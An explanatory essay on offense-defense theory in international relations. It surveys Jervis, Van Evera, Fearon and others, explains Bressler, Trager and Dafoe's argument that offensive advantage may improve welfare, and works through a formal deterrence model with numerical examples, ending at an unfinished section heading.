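# The offense-defense balance and whether offensive advantage can improve welfare under international anarchy

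## Anarchy, the security dilemma and the usual case against offensive advantage

Offense-defense theory, a branch of international relations, explains war and peace largely by how easy it is to attack compared with defending, when each side's forces are held fixed. Scholars call this the offense-defense balance. Fortresses, oceans and mountain ranges favor the defender, while siege guns and fast armored columns favor the attacker. When the balance favors attackers, theorists speak of offensive advantage. Most of them think it is bad for nearly everyone, because they expect it to bring more wars, bigger armies and deeper suspicion. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a formal model to challenge part of that view. Understanding their challenge requires knowing the older argument, which begins with the absence of a world government.

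### Anarchy, deterrence and the security dilemma

In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them, not chaos. Governments that sign a treaty have no equivalent of the court that enforces a contract between firms, so they must rely on each other's word and whatever force they can muster. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), on which most later work builds, adds that even if both governments are content with their borders today, neither can bind its successors to stay content.

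States protect themselves by deterrence, which means trying to convince a possible attacker that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Deterrence usually takes arms, which can alarm neighboring states. This is an example of the security dilemma, the problem that steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. The idea goes back at least to a 1950 article by John Herz.

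Take two neighbors, A and B, with 100 units of military force each and no designs on each other's land. A's leaders worry about who will govern B in ten years, so they build up to 160. Whether B should worry depends on how much force an attacker needs:

- If an attacker needs three times the defender's force, 160 units are no threat to 100. B can do nothing and remain safe.
- If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's force, A could now conquer B. B must grow to about 107 to be out of reach, a modest response that does not endanger A.
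- If an attacker can win with only 0.8 times the defender's force, B needs more than 200 units to be safe from A's 160. A then needs more than 250 to be safe from B, and so on upward. No pair of force levels leaves both countries safe at once.

Real governments have reasoned in much this way. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain an advantage; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

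The example also shows a gap in the usual account. When B matches A's build-up, A ends up poorer but not necessarily less safe than before. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) makes this objection to Jervis's account. Jervis's fuller account relies on governments' tendency to assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives. Glaser replies that this is a logical mistake, since a government with no new information has no reason to change its opinion of its rival. Such mistakes may well be common, but even without them, both countries have paid for arms they would rather not have bought.

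### Jervis's four situations

Anarchy is always present, so it cannot explain why some periods are more peaceful than others. Jervis looked for the explanation in two factors, the first being whether offense or defense has the advantage. By offensive advantage, Jervis meant that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own, though later writers have proposed several rival definitions. Arms races are hard to stop if offsetting a dollar spent on attack takes more than a dollar of defense. If the forces already in place do better by striking than by waiting, crises also become hard to resolve without war.

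The other question is whether outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress cannot invade another country, and a militia that fights well only on home soil doesn't threaten other states. When such differences are visible, states that want only security can buy arms that don't threaten others, recognize each other by what they buy, and get warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive arms. But the distinction is often unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border against France. The forts would protect Germany from France while it pressured its neighbors to the east.

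Put together, the two questions give four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: a state can protect itself only by threatening others, and attack is the best protection | The security dilemma exists but is milder; states that want only security can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves |

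Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right cell. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but armies behind fortifications can also advance. For the bottom left cell he offered only a hypothetical case, in which two nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines and both become very good at hunting submarines.

Europe before the First World War came closest to the doubly dangerous cell, but only because its leaders wrongly believed their weapons favored attack. They expected short, decisive wars like Bismarck's. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that the period would have been doubly stable if governments had understood this.

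Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as the equivalent of defensive advantage, even though no state can block a large nuclear attack. If the victim can still retaliate, the attacker will be destroyed in turn, so attacking makes no sense. These forces were also cheap. By Jervis's figure, the United States in the 1970s spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself.

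### Why offensive advantage looks harmful to everyone

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) makes the fullest case against offensive advantage, listing ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. Van Evera uses "offense dominant" loosely, to describe times when conquest is easier than usual, because conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms.

The first item on the list is the temptation to attack. When conquest is easy, aggressors lose less and succeed more often, and a thoroughly beaten victim cannot retaliate later. Even fairly benign powers may then attack when they see an opportunity.

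Fear can also lead states with no desire for conquest to act much like aggressors. A country whose borders are hard to defend seeks better ones, as well as buffer territory and secure supplies of raw materials, all of which usually belong to other states. It also resists its rivals' gains more fiercely, since a rival can use one small conquest to launch a larger one. Each government knows that its neighbors face the same pressures, so it expects worse behavior from them.

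Van Evera shows why offensive advantage encourages pre-emption, which means attacking because one expects to be attacked. Suppose a surprise strike could turn a two-to-one inferiority into a two-to-one superiority. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the strike achieves little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If conquest takes only one and a half to one, the same strike turns a country that could be conquered into one that can conquer its opponent. Each government knows that the other can work this out too, so each has more reason to expect an attack. Offensive advantage also makes preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, more attractive for a similar reason, since small shifts in strength can then determine who can conquer whom.

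The summer of 1914 is close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments faced the same crisis on land and at sea. Jervis notes that on land both sides believed whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, and their armies rushed at each other. At sea, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbor, so the governments had their navies prepare to defend.

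Offensive advantage also speeds up arms races. If the opening weeks may decide a war, states cannot rely on a large economy that could build an army in two years, so they keep big forces ready in peacetime. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre argued that France needed a larger standing army because a war would be decided before the reservists had mobilized. Secrecy pushes spending up further. Governments that cannot see what a rival has must plan for the worst, since wasting money is better than risking a fatal shortfall. Van Evera adds that armed services tend to exaggerate threats, and that secrecy leaves them as the only judges of those threats.

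Offensive advantage makes diplomacy harder. Governments gain more from cheating on agreements when a small military edge can win a war, so they trust agreements less and insist on closer inspection, just when they are least willing to let inspectors in. They bargain harder and leave more disputes unsettled. They are also more inclined to attempt a fait accompli, a sudden move they cannot reverse without humiliation, in the hope that the rival will give way. Jervis adds that a short war leaves no time to find allies after fighting starts, so states commit to alliances beforehand and lose flexibility.

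The last item on Van Evera's list is that offensive advantage reinforces itself. States buy more of whatever works, so they buy offensive forces, which make conquest easier still. They also cannot risk losing an ally, so they back even reckless ones. Van Evera concedes one opposing effect, that peaceful states hurry to help an aggressor's victims because they know they could be next, but judges it too weak to offset the rest. Van Evera adds that all ten dangers arise even when leaders only believe that offense has the advantage.

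### Doubts about the usual case

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, questions whether these pressures lead to more war. He argues that because war is costly for both sides, there should normally be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A theory linking offensive advantage to war must therefore explain why the two governments fail to find that settlement, as well as why attack becomes more attractive. Fearon objects that Jervis and Van Evera mostly omit this explanation. He grants that an advantage in striking first makes failure more likely, because it shrinks the set of deals that both sides would accept.

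But Fearon also argues that offensive advantage can discourage war. When offense is strong, wars more often end in total victory or total defeat, so rulers who want to survive have reason to be careful. A ruler protected by strong defenses can fight over a border province for years with little fear of losing the capital. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have argued for caution on these grounds. That is thin evidence, since a government that never seriously considers a war leaves little record of why. Fearon's argument concerns how often wars begin and does not address the expense of standing armies.

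A further difficulty for the usual case is that wars may do less damage when offense has the advantage. Jervis writes that when striking first pays, victory tends to be "relatively quick, bloodless, and decisive", and that when defense dominates, wars tend to become stalemates that can be won only with enormous losses. He treats the lower losses of offensive wars as a danger because they tempt governments to start wars, but they are also a benefit to states' welfare. Van Evera would dispute how large that benefit is, having argued in earlier work that such wars kill more people in less time.

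The best outcome for two states would be lasting peace with no arms, and theorists call the shortfall from it the costs of anarchy. Armed peace falls short because soldiers and weapons use up resources for as long as they deter an attack, even if no shot is fired. Given this expense, could states ever be better off in a world that favors attackers than in one where neither side has the edge?

Bressler and colleagues argue that greater offensive advantage could improve welfare, because the welfare of states follows a U-shape as offensive advantage grows. Welfare is highest when defenders have a strong advantage, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when attackers have a strong advantage. In the middle, states spend heavily to deter one another and fight long, destructive wars when deterrence fails. Under strong offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter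 and less destructive.

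## What offensive advantage means and whether it can be measured

Theorists have defined offensive advantage in at least five ways, and a weapon that favors attackers under one definition can favor defenders under another. Many disputes about whether offensive advantage causes war are partly about which definition to use.

### Five meanings

Offensive advantage most commonly means that territory is easy to take. Van Evera suggests measuring this either by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources, or by how large a resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success.

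In a 1998 article, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed the balance as a cost ratio, which is what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory divided by what the defender spends on its own. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on its army and a neighbor would have to spend $30 billion to conquer it, so the ratio is 3. If better siege guns cut the neighbor's cost to $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5, and defending is still cheaper than attacking, but by much less.

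A third meaning is the gain from striking first. Fearon defines the balance in roughly this way, as the value to a state of attacking minus the value of defending. Suppose a government rates peace at 60, attacking at 40 and fighting off an attack at 30. If a new weapon makes defense harder and lowers the last figure to 15, the gap between attacking and defending grows from 10 to 25, so the balance moves toward offense. But attacking is still worth 40, which is less than peace. Fearon concludes that such a shift need not make war more likely, because a government can choose whether to attack but not whether its rival does. The gap does matter if a government expects to be attacked anyway, because it must then choose between attacking, worth 40, and defending, worth 15.

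Offensive advantage can also mean that destruction is easy, even without conquest. Bombers, missiles and perhaps cyber operations can wreck a country's power stations without an army crossing the border. Fearon points out that governments have a reason to fight on foreign soil instead of their own when weapons ruin the surrounding towns and countryside. By his definition these weapons favor the offense, although they make war more destructive.

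Finally, some writers speak of offensive advantage when wars are quick and decisive. Fearon treats this as a separate matter, because a change such as faster transport may make both total victory and total defeat more likely without helping attackers more than defenders. To show why the difference matters, he considers two rulers who dislike risk, each with satisfaction equal to the square root of the share of territory they hold. If war brings everything or nothing with equal chances, its average value to each ruler is 0.5, the same as holding 25 percent of the territory for certain. If total victory, total defeat and a stalemate that leaves each side with half are equally likely, the average rises to about 0.57, the same as holding 32 percent for certain. The rulers therefore have more room for a deal when war is decisive, because they could settle on any division between 25 and 75 percent,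 compared with only 32 to 68 percent when a stalemate is possible.

### Three hard cases

Secure nuclear forces, which can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, make conquest nearly impossible and destruction very easy. But Fearon notes that the same weapons on bombers crowded onto exposed airfields would give an advantage to whoever struck first. He is unsure whether nuclear weapons keep the peace by favoring defenders or by making war more dangerous for everyone.

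In the late seventeenth century, fortresses gave defenders an advantage against conquest but not against plunder. Vauban, the military engineer of Louis XIV, designed fortresses that more than made up for improvements in artillery. An army that marched past one either left its supply lines exposed or weakened itself by detaching troops to watch the garrison. Fearon explains that attackers could enter the country but could not control it without taking the fortified towns. Villages outside the walls were unprotected, so an invader could plunder land it had no hope of keeping.

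A large gain from striking first does not always lead to conquest. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a morning, and its army took the Sinai within a week. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank or damaged eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor, but Japan had no means of conquering the United States and lost the war nearly four years later.

| Meaning of offensive advantage | Secure nuclear forces on both sides | Fortress line | Surprise air strike |
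|---|---|---|---|
| Territory is easy to take | No | No | Only if an army can follow up |
| Attacking forces are cheap relative to defending ones | No | No | Yes against exposed aircraft, but not necessarily for a whole war |
| Striking first brings a large gain | No | No | Yes |
| Destruction is easy without conquest | Yes | Only outside the walls | Yes |
| Wars are quick and decisive | Quick, but probably without a winner | No | Sometimes |

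### What to count as part of the balance

Writers who define the balance by how easy conquest is disagree about which causes to include. Keir Lieber argued in 2000 for looking at technology alone. Jervis included geography and also mentioned nationalism. Van Evera went furthest, adding domestic politics and diplomacy. He counted diplomacy on the grounds that conquest is harder when other powers can be relied on to resist an aggressor.

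A list this long makes the theory harder to test. Richard Betts complained of a "gross megavariable", according to a review of the debate from the US Air Force's Air University Press. If the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, the claim that easy conquest leads to war is nearly true by definition. Fearon objects to including diplomacy for the same reason. Finding that "defensive diplomacy" prevents war is close to finding that states which try to avoid war have fewer wars. He adds that Van Evera's account of nineteenth-century Europe depends almost entirely on judgments about whether Britain and Bismarck were opposing would-be aggressors, and very little on weapons.

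Diplomacy may also respond to technology and cancel its effect. Governments that fear an offensive weapon may ally against anyone who tries to use it, as Fearon suggests the European powers did after Napoleon. Governments may also neglect their alliances when strong defenses make them feel safe, as in the 1930s. Anyone who combines weapons and alliances into a single measure will miss this response.

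Differences in skill are also hard to separate from the offense-defense balance. Fearon argues that Germany overran France in 1940 because it had learned to use tanks before its rivals did, not because tanks favored the offense, as many writers conclude. In his view, this changed the balance of power but not the offense-defense balance. In the 1970s and 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large numbers of tanks, yet analysts commonly described the front between them as favoring defenders, even leaving nuclear weapons aside. Glaser and Kaufmann try to exclude skill by assuming that both sides use their weapons as well as possible, but their critics say that the cost ratio still mixes up the balance with power and skill. Fearon thinks analysts should assume the best use of a technology when judging the technology itself, but need to know governments' actual plans when predicting what they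 will do next year.

Stephen Biddle centered the theory on how armies use their forces. He argued that the best defenses are usually deep ones, in which the defender gives up some ground and counterattacks with reserves. Bressler and colleagues cite the German defense at the Second Battle of the Aisne in 1917 and the Soviet defense at Kursk in 1943 as examples. An attacker may advance against such a defense while losing the battle, so ground gained in the first few days is a poor measure of the offense-defense balance.

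Biddle applied the balance to single operations, while Glaser and Kaufmann insisted that it describes whole wars. The balance can differ greatly between the two levels. Germany won a series of huge encirclement battles in the Soviet Union in 1941 but had lost the war four years later.

Bressler and colleagues treat the offense-defense balance as specific to each pair of countries rather than common to a whole era. For centuries France was more exposed to attack from Germany than from Britain, because British armies had to cross the English Channel. Napoleon's armies moved quickly through the rich farmland of central Europe by living off the land, but in Russia they needed long supply columns, which slowed them down, so the same army with the same methods faced a stronger defensive advantage there. Fearon goes further and says one invention could favor offense for one state and defense for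 another. A weapon that kills many civilians might make an autocracy keener to fight abroad, while making a democracy fight harder at home.

### Levy's charge and the replies to it

In 1984 Jack Levy reviewed the uses of the offense-defense balance and concluded that the concept was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical analysis. A hypothesis that made sense under one definition was often implausible, or true by definition, under another. Levy's criticism has lasted because scholars have since added more definitions, including many of those above.

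Fearon agrees with Levy that nobody can determine a period's overall offense-defense balance by inspecting its weapons. Inventions appear at the same time and shift the balance in different directions. In the nineteenth century, railways made armies more mobile while breech-loading rifles made defenders deadlier, and no common scale exists for comparing these effects. Even a single weapon is hard to classify. John Mearsheimer, for example, doubted the usual assumption that greater mobility helps the attacker in tank warfare. A figure for the whole international system would also have to combine the different balances of many pairs of states.

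Glaser and Kaufmann respond by measuring the balance as a cost ratio instead of classifying weapons. Military planners already estimate what size of force it would take to defeat a given opponent, and calculating the ratio requires little more than that. This seems a good answer for one pair of countries at one time. But as Fearon notes, Glaser and Kaufmann gave up the idea of a system-wide balance, and so gave up hope of explaining why some centuries had more wars than others.

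In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Lynn-Jones, then the editor of *International Security*, finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive but suggests that scholars stop looking for a single offense-defense balance. There may be separate balances globally, regionally and between pairs of states, each with its own theory and predictions. This answers the charge of vagueness, provided that each author picks a definition and keeps to it. It also means that evidence for one version of the theory does not automatically support the others.

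Fearon prefers to infer the balance from the wars of a period. Long wars of attrition in which little territory changed hands indicate that defense had the advantage, and short, decisive wars indicate that offense did. This avoids having to add up the effects of different weapons, but it only works over several decades, because a shorter period contains too few wars. It also counts anything that makes wars decisive as offensive advantage, although Fearon's own definition distinguishes the two. Levy had earlier warned that a scholar who infers the balance from the success of attackers cannot then use it to explain their success, though the scholar can still use it to predict how often wars break out.

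### Does the balance predict war?

Fearon used his method to compare Europe in 1648–1789 with Europe in 1815–1913, relying on Levy's list of wars that involved great powers. Long sieges and wars of attrition filled the earlier period, so he classed it as the more defensive of the two. The usual theory would predict fewer wars in it, but there were more:

| | 1648–1789 (defense stronger) | 1815–1913 (offense stronger) |
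|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 0.14 a year | 0.04 a year |
| Average battle deaths in wars involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

Only four wars in the later period had great powers on both sides: the Crimean War, the war of Italian unification in 1859, and Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

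These figures count against the claim that offensive advantage is the main cause of war, but they are a weak test of whether it has any effect. Two periods allow only one comparison, and much else changed in Europe between them. Fearon himself notes that wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495, which suggests that some slower cause was at work.

He also reports evidence that supports offense-defense theory. Of 67 wars between states after 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. The theory predicts this because distance favors the defender, although neighbors also have more to quarrel about. The long peace between the great powers after 1945 also fits the theory, if nuclear weapons count as defensive.

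Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested more formally whether shifts in the offense-defense balance affect the number of wars and militarized disputes across the international system. Militarized disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The paper used event-count models, which estimate how the number of events in each period changes with conditions at the time. The results cast doubt on the idea that shifts in the balance have an important effect on either wars or disputes. They also did not support the stronger claim that the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do.

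Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, reached a more favorable result with a different design. Adams examined great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 to see whether technology could explain when states attacked and when conquest occurred. Adams treated deterrence as a separate category from offense and defense, rather than counting nuclear weapons as defense. Technology was "a significant predictor of both conquest and attack".

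The two results do not necessarily conflict. A system-wide count assigns the whole world a single balance at any given time, so if the balance differs between pairs of states, averaging will hide much of its effect. Adams studied a small group of powerful states, for which a shared level of technology is a more reasonable assumption. But that group includes the nuclear powers during the long peace after 1945, and if the peace had other causes, Adams's method could attribute their effects to technology.

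In *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, Nilsson (2012) tested the theory's predictions about how long wars last, using wars from 1817 to 1992, and found that the predictions failed. Nilsson also argued that arms races and fear of aggression should be milder under offensive advantage than most theorists assume. Together, these studies give only modest support to the claim that offensive advantage causes war, and their results depend heavily on how researchers measure the balance.

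### Rosato's case that the balance makes little difference

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the theory on broader grounds, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma, whatever the balance, and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. This is a structural realist argument, one that traces state behavior to anarchy and the distribution of power. Jervis had thought that strong defenses, or arms that reveal a state's intentions, could ease or even remove the dilemma. Rosato compares the logic of the two theories, reviews the record from 1871 to 1990, and concludes that structural realism explains the dilemma better.

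This period is awkward for offense-defense theory because it includes the decades when both superpowers had secure nuclear forces. Jervis regarded such forces as equivalent to defensive advantage, yet both superpowers kept building weapons. Defenders of the theory can answer that governments often misjudge the balance, as they did before 1914. That answer is fair in some cases, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders attribute every exception to error.

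Even if Rosato is right, the balance could affect how much competition costs. Rosato claims that great powers compete "more or less intensely", and the difference between more and less intense competition may cost a large share of a country's income. The U-shape argument depends on those costs and does not require any balance to free states from competition altogether.

### The meaning used in the U-shape model

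Bressler and colleagues define the balance as everything other than arms levels that raises an attacker's chance of winning relative to the defender's. They represent it with a single number, m. When m is 1, a state with given forces has the same chance of winning whether it attacks or defends. Higher values favor the attacker and lower values the defender. They count arms separately, so a larger army is not an offensive advantage in this sense.

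The definition follows the broad view and includes technology, doctrine, geography, nationalism and psychology. People may fight harder to keep what they think is theirs than to gain something new, which helps defenders. Threats can raise or lower m. The Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan threatened enemies with massacre so that they would surrender without a fight, and destroyed Baghdad in 1258 when its caliph refused. Two years later he sent a similar threat to the Mamluk sultan of Egypt. The sultan told his troops that they must win or die horribly, and they beat the Mongols at Ain Jalut.

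The attacker is whichever side strikes first, regardless of who declared war or who wanted it. Prussia declared war on France in 1806, but Napoleon invaded before the Prussians could act, so France was the attacker. In the model, both sides can also attack at once, as Germany and France did in August 1914.

The model gives both states equal resources and the same m, so it merges two of the meanings that the Pearl Harbor example distinguishes. If the side that strikes first wins 70 percent of the time with equal arms, an attacker has a 70 percent chance of conquest, and striking first instead of second is worth 40 percentage points. The first striker's chance of winning therefore determines both values. Fearon warns against confusing the balance with an attacker's chance of winning, since a state may win through superior strength, but that confusion cannot arise between two equally strong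 states.

The model treats destructiveness separately, as the cost of war. Secure nuclear forces therefore raise the cost of war without changing m, although Bressler and colleagues add that nuclear weapons could create extreme offensive advantage if one side could destroy all of the other's forces in a first strike. In the simpler versions of the model, every war ends with one state eliminated, so m determines who conquers whom but not whether a war ends in conquest. Only the most elaborate version allows stalemates, by treating a war as a series of operations.

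Such a broad definition is convenient in a model, where the theorist can set m to any value. Applying the results to two real countries requires estimating everything that m covers, including how hard their soldiers would fight to defend their homes.

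## How deterrence makes peace costly

Bressler and colleagues built their argument on a model from Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. Fearon asked how much two states must spend on arms to keep the peace when each would gain from conquering the other. These states know each other's aims and strength exactly, unlike the governments in most accounts of the security dilemma. Peace is still expensive because the states must pay for deterrence every year, and this spending makes peace less attractive.

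### Two states and a formula for war

Two identical states each receive resources worth 1 in every period. They simultaneously choose what share to spend on arms, called the arms burden, a. Each then sees the other's choice and decides whether to attack. Arms last for one period, like soldiers on annual contracts, so a state that wants the same protection next period must spend again. If neither attacks, both consume what they did not spend on arms and continue to the next period. A war ends with one state permanently conquering the other.

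Four numbers describe the states' interests:

- γ (gamma) is the value per period of the issues they dispute, such as fishing rights or influence over a smaller neighbor. In peace each state gets half of it, and after a war the winner gets all of it.
- c is the cost of war to the winner. The model spreads it evenly over all periods from the war onward, which is only a convenience.
- μ (mu) is the value of conquest, where 1 means that the conquered country is worth as much to the conqueror as its own.
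- δ (delta) is the weight on the future. If δ is 0.9, a payoff one period from now counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today.

A contest success function turns both sides' arms into a chance of winning. With a for the attacker's arms and â for the defender's, the attacker wins with probability

p = m·a / (m·a + â)

Here m is the offensive advantage. If m is 0.5 and the two sides have equal arms, the attacker wins one time in three. It needs twice the defender's arms for an even chance. If m is 2, the attacker wins two times in three with equal arms, and the defender needs twice the attacker's arms for an even chance.

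In Fearon's formula, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two forces, so doubling both armies changes nothing. Real conflicts may not work this way. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment favors attackers at low levels and defenders at high levels. If so, deterrence may cost less between heavily armed states than Fearon's formula implies, and more between lightly armed ones.

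### The war constraint

A payoff of x in every period has a present value of x/(1 − δ). If both states spend â on arms and never fight, peace is therefore worth this much to each of them:

(1 − â + γ/2) / (1 − δ)

A state that wins a war gets the prize of victory, φ (phi):

φ = [γ − c + δ(1 + μ)] / (1 − δ)

The winner keeps its own resources, takes over the loser's, controls all the disputed issues and pays the cost of the war. It no longer needs arms, because it has no rival left. The loser gets nothing from then on.

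Now suppose one state plans a surprise. It expects its rival to spend â as usual, and it chooses a much higher a for itself and attacks. The rival sees the build-up too late to match it. The attacker consumes 1 − a in that period and wins the prize with probability p. Peace can last only if this plan is no better than staying at peace, even when the attacker picks the best possible a. This is the war constraint:

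(1 − â + γ/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ the highest value, over all choices of a, of 1 − a + p·φ

The deterrent arms level, a*, is the smallest â that satisfies this condition. Two states that want to keep the peace as cheaply as possible will both spend a* in every period.

Satisfying the war constraint makes peace possible but does not always guarantee it. Bressler and colleagues point out that when m is above 1, two states may still attack because each expects the other to and would rather attack than defend. When m is below 1, a state that expects an attack would rather defend, so peace is the only outcome if the constraint is satisfied.

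### A worked example

With the illustrative values γ = 0.5, δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, peace is worth 12.5 − 10â to each state. The prize of victory is 13.5, made up of 5 for the disputed issues, 9 for the winner's own resources from the next period on, and 4.5 for the conquered country, less 5 for the war. Two-thirds of the prize is thus future income that the attacker already had and would put at risk by attacking.

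Complete disarmament cannot last with these numbers. A state facing an unarmed neighbor could conquer it with a trivial force. It would consume almost all of its resources this period and then collect the prize, for a total of about 14.5, compared with 12.5 under unarmed peace.

Against a rival that spends enough to deter it, an attacker does best to put everything into arms. With m at 0.5 and the defender spending 0.074, for instance, raising the attacker's arms from 0.9 to 1 costs it 0.1 in consumption. Its chance of winning rises by about 1.2 percentage points, which is worth about 0.17. So a can be set to 1, and peace requires

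12.5 − 10â ≥ 13.5m / (m + â)

Solving this for different values of m gives the following results.

| Offensive advantage (m) | Force ratio an attacker needs for even odds | Deterrent arms level (a*) | Chance that a surprise attack would win | Value of peace to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 to 1 | 0.03 | 91% | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.07 | 87% | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.11 | 84% | 11.4 |
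| 0.7 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.20 | 78% | 10.5 |
| 0.715 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.27 | 73% | 9.8 |

When m exceeds about 0.715, no arms burden satisfies the constraint, so peace cannot hold. In this example, deterrence fails even though defenders still have the advantage.

A state with an 87 percent chance of victory is still deterred from attacking, because winning is worth only 13.5, compared with 11.8 for continued peace, and losing would leave it with nothing.

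The attacker's chances fall as the balance moves in its favor, from 87 percent at m = 0.5 to 73 percent at m = 0.715. This illustrates Fearon's point that states arm in response to the balance. Defenders facing better siege guns buy more troops, which makes peace more expensive, and in the example they buy so many that a surprise attack becomes less promising than before. Someone who judged the offense-defense balance by attackers' prospects would wrongly conclude that defense had grown stronger.

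### Why arming makes peace less attractive

Arms reduce an attacker's expected gain, but also everyone's gain from peace. Fearon describes this as a feedback loop, and the example shows how large the effect is.

Suppose m is 0.5 and B has no arms to pay for in peacetime. A can deter B by spending 0.040. A must keep paying this for as long as peace lasts, so it values peace at 12.1 instead of 12.5 and is more willing to gamble on a war that would end the expense. B therefore has to spend 0.058 to deter A. That expense makes B more willing to fight, so A needs 0.066, then B needs 0.070, and so on until both settle at 0.074. Almost half of the final spending comes from this feedback, even though neither government has become greedier or more suspicious.

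The loop matters more as offense grows stronger. At m = 0.715, the burden starts at 0.057 and settles at 0.267, so nearly four-fifths of it comes from each state's reaction to the other's expenses. If offense is any stronger, the process never settles.

This is because more arms lower the value of peace as well as the value of attacking, and deterrence improves only if the value of attacking falls more. At m = 0.5 and an arms burden of 0.074, adding 0.01 to both states' burdens lowers the value of attacking by about 0.2 and the value of peace by 0.1, so deterrence improves. At m = 0.715 and a burden of 0.267, the same increase lowers both by 0.1, so more arms no longer improve deterrence.

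States can also have too many arms for peace to last. With m at 0.5, any burden between 0.07 and 0.68 satisfies the constraint. If both states had to spend more than 0.68, each would prefer to fight, even though an attacker's chance of winning would be well below 50 percent.

The model also gives a reason why the two governments fail to settle, which Fearon had found missing from the usual theory. Both states would prefer to disarm together, but under anarchy nobody can enforce the deal, and each has a reason to break it at any arms burden below a*. When no a* exists, even heavily armed states cannot reach a peace that both would keep.

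### Costly peace from Kant to Jackson and Morelli

The idea that states may go to war to escape the expense of peace is much older than the model. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that standing armies push states to outdo one another until peace is more of a burden than a short war, and that states then attack to get rid of the burden. Bressler and colleagues, who credit Fearon with noticing this precedent, see something similar in Nazi Germany, whose military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938.

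Robert Powell formalized the idea in a 1993 article, *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*. In his model, two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption and decide whether to attack. They cannot bargain over disputed issues or pay each other to keep the peace, so the model leaves open whether a deal might prevent war.

In 2009 Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli studied a similar game in which both states choose their arms at the same time. Suppose each state expects the other to spend 0.074, as in the example with m at 0.5. If one state unexpectedly cut its spending to 0.05, its rival would notice but would not attack, because with only 0.074 in arms that period it would have a 43 percent chance of winning. If the rival had expected the cut, however, it would have armed fully and attacked. Neither level of spending is stable, so the states in Jackson and Morelli's model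 vary their arms unpredictably and sometimes end up at war.

Fearon avoids this outcome by letting arms influence how the states divide the disputed issues, so a state that cuts its forces gets a worse deal in every dispute. Without an agreement, both states would arm beyond what deterrence requires as they competed for a larger share of the issues. They can agree to arm less, with each threatening to resume the competition if the other cheats, but they cannot go below a* without inviting an attack.

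This works only if competition over the issues would by itself push arms above a*, a substantial assumption that Fearon makes and Bressler and colleagues adopt from him. Suppose each state's share of the issues equals its share of total arms. Competition would then lead each state to spend γ/4, or 0.125 in the example, which exceeds a* only when m is below 0.625. For the most expensive forms of peace in the table, the outcome of disputes would have to depend more sharply on arms than it does under this rule. Otherwise states would be tempted to spend less than a* on arms, and peace would be riskier than the table suggests.

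The three models above treat arms as a yearly expense, but in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), weapons accumulate. Each state can add one unit of arms per period, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if it has a certain multiple of the defender's arms. Both states build until neither could reach that multiple by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, they stop at one unit each. They stop at two units if the required ratio is two to one, three if it is 1.5 to one, and eleven if it is 1.1 to one. As the ratio approaches one to one, the number of units they build grows without limit.

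In a version where the chance of winning changes smoothly with arms, the states may instead fight at the very beginning if building up to a stable level would cost so much that both prefer an even chance of conquest. War to avoid the cost of peace can therefore occur even if arms last more than one period, but the cost itself depends on how long they last. In the 2011 model, weapons never wear out and cost nothing to keep, so states stop paying once they reach a stable level. Real warships and missiles last for decades but need crews and maintenance, so actual spending probably falls between the two models.

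### What raises and lowers the price

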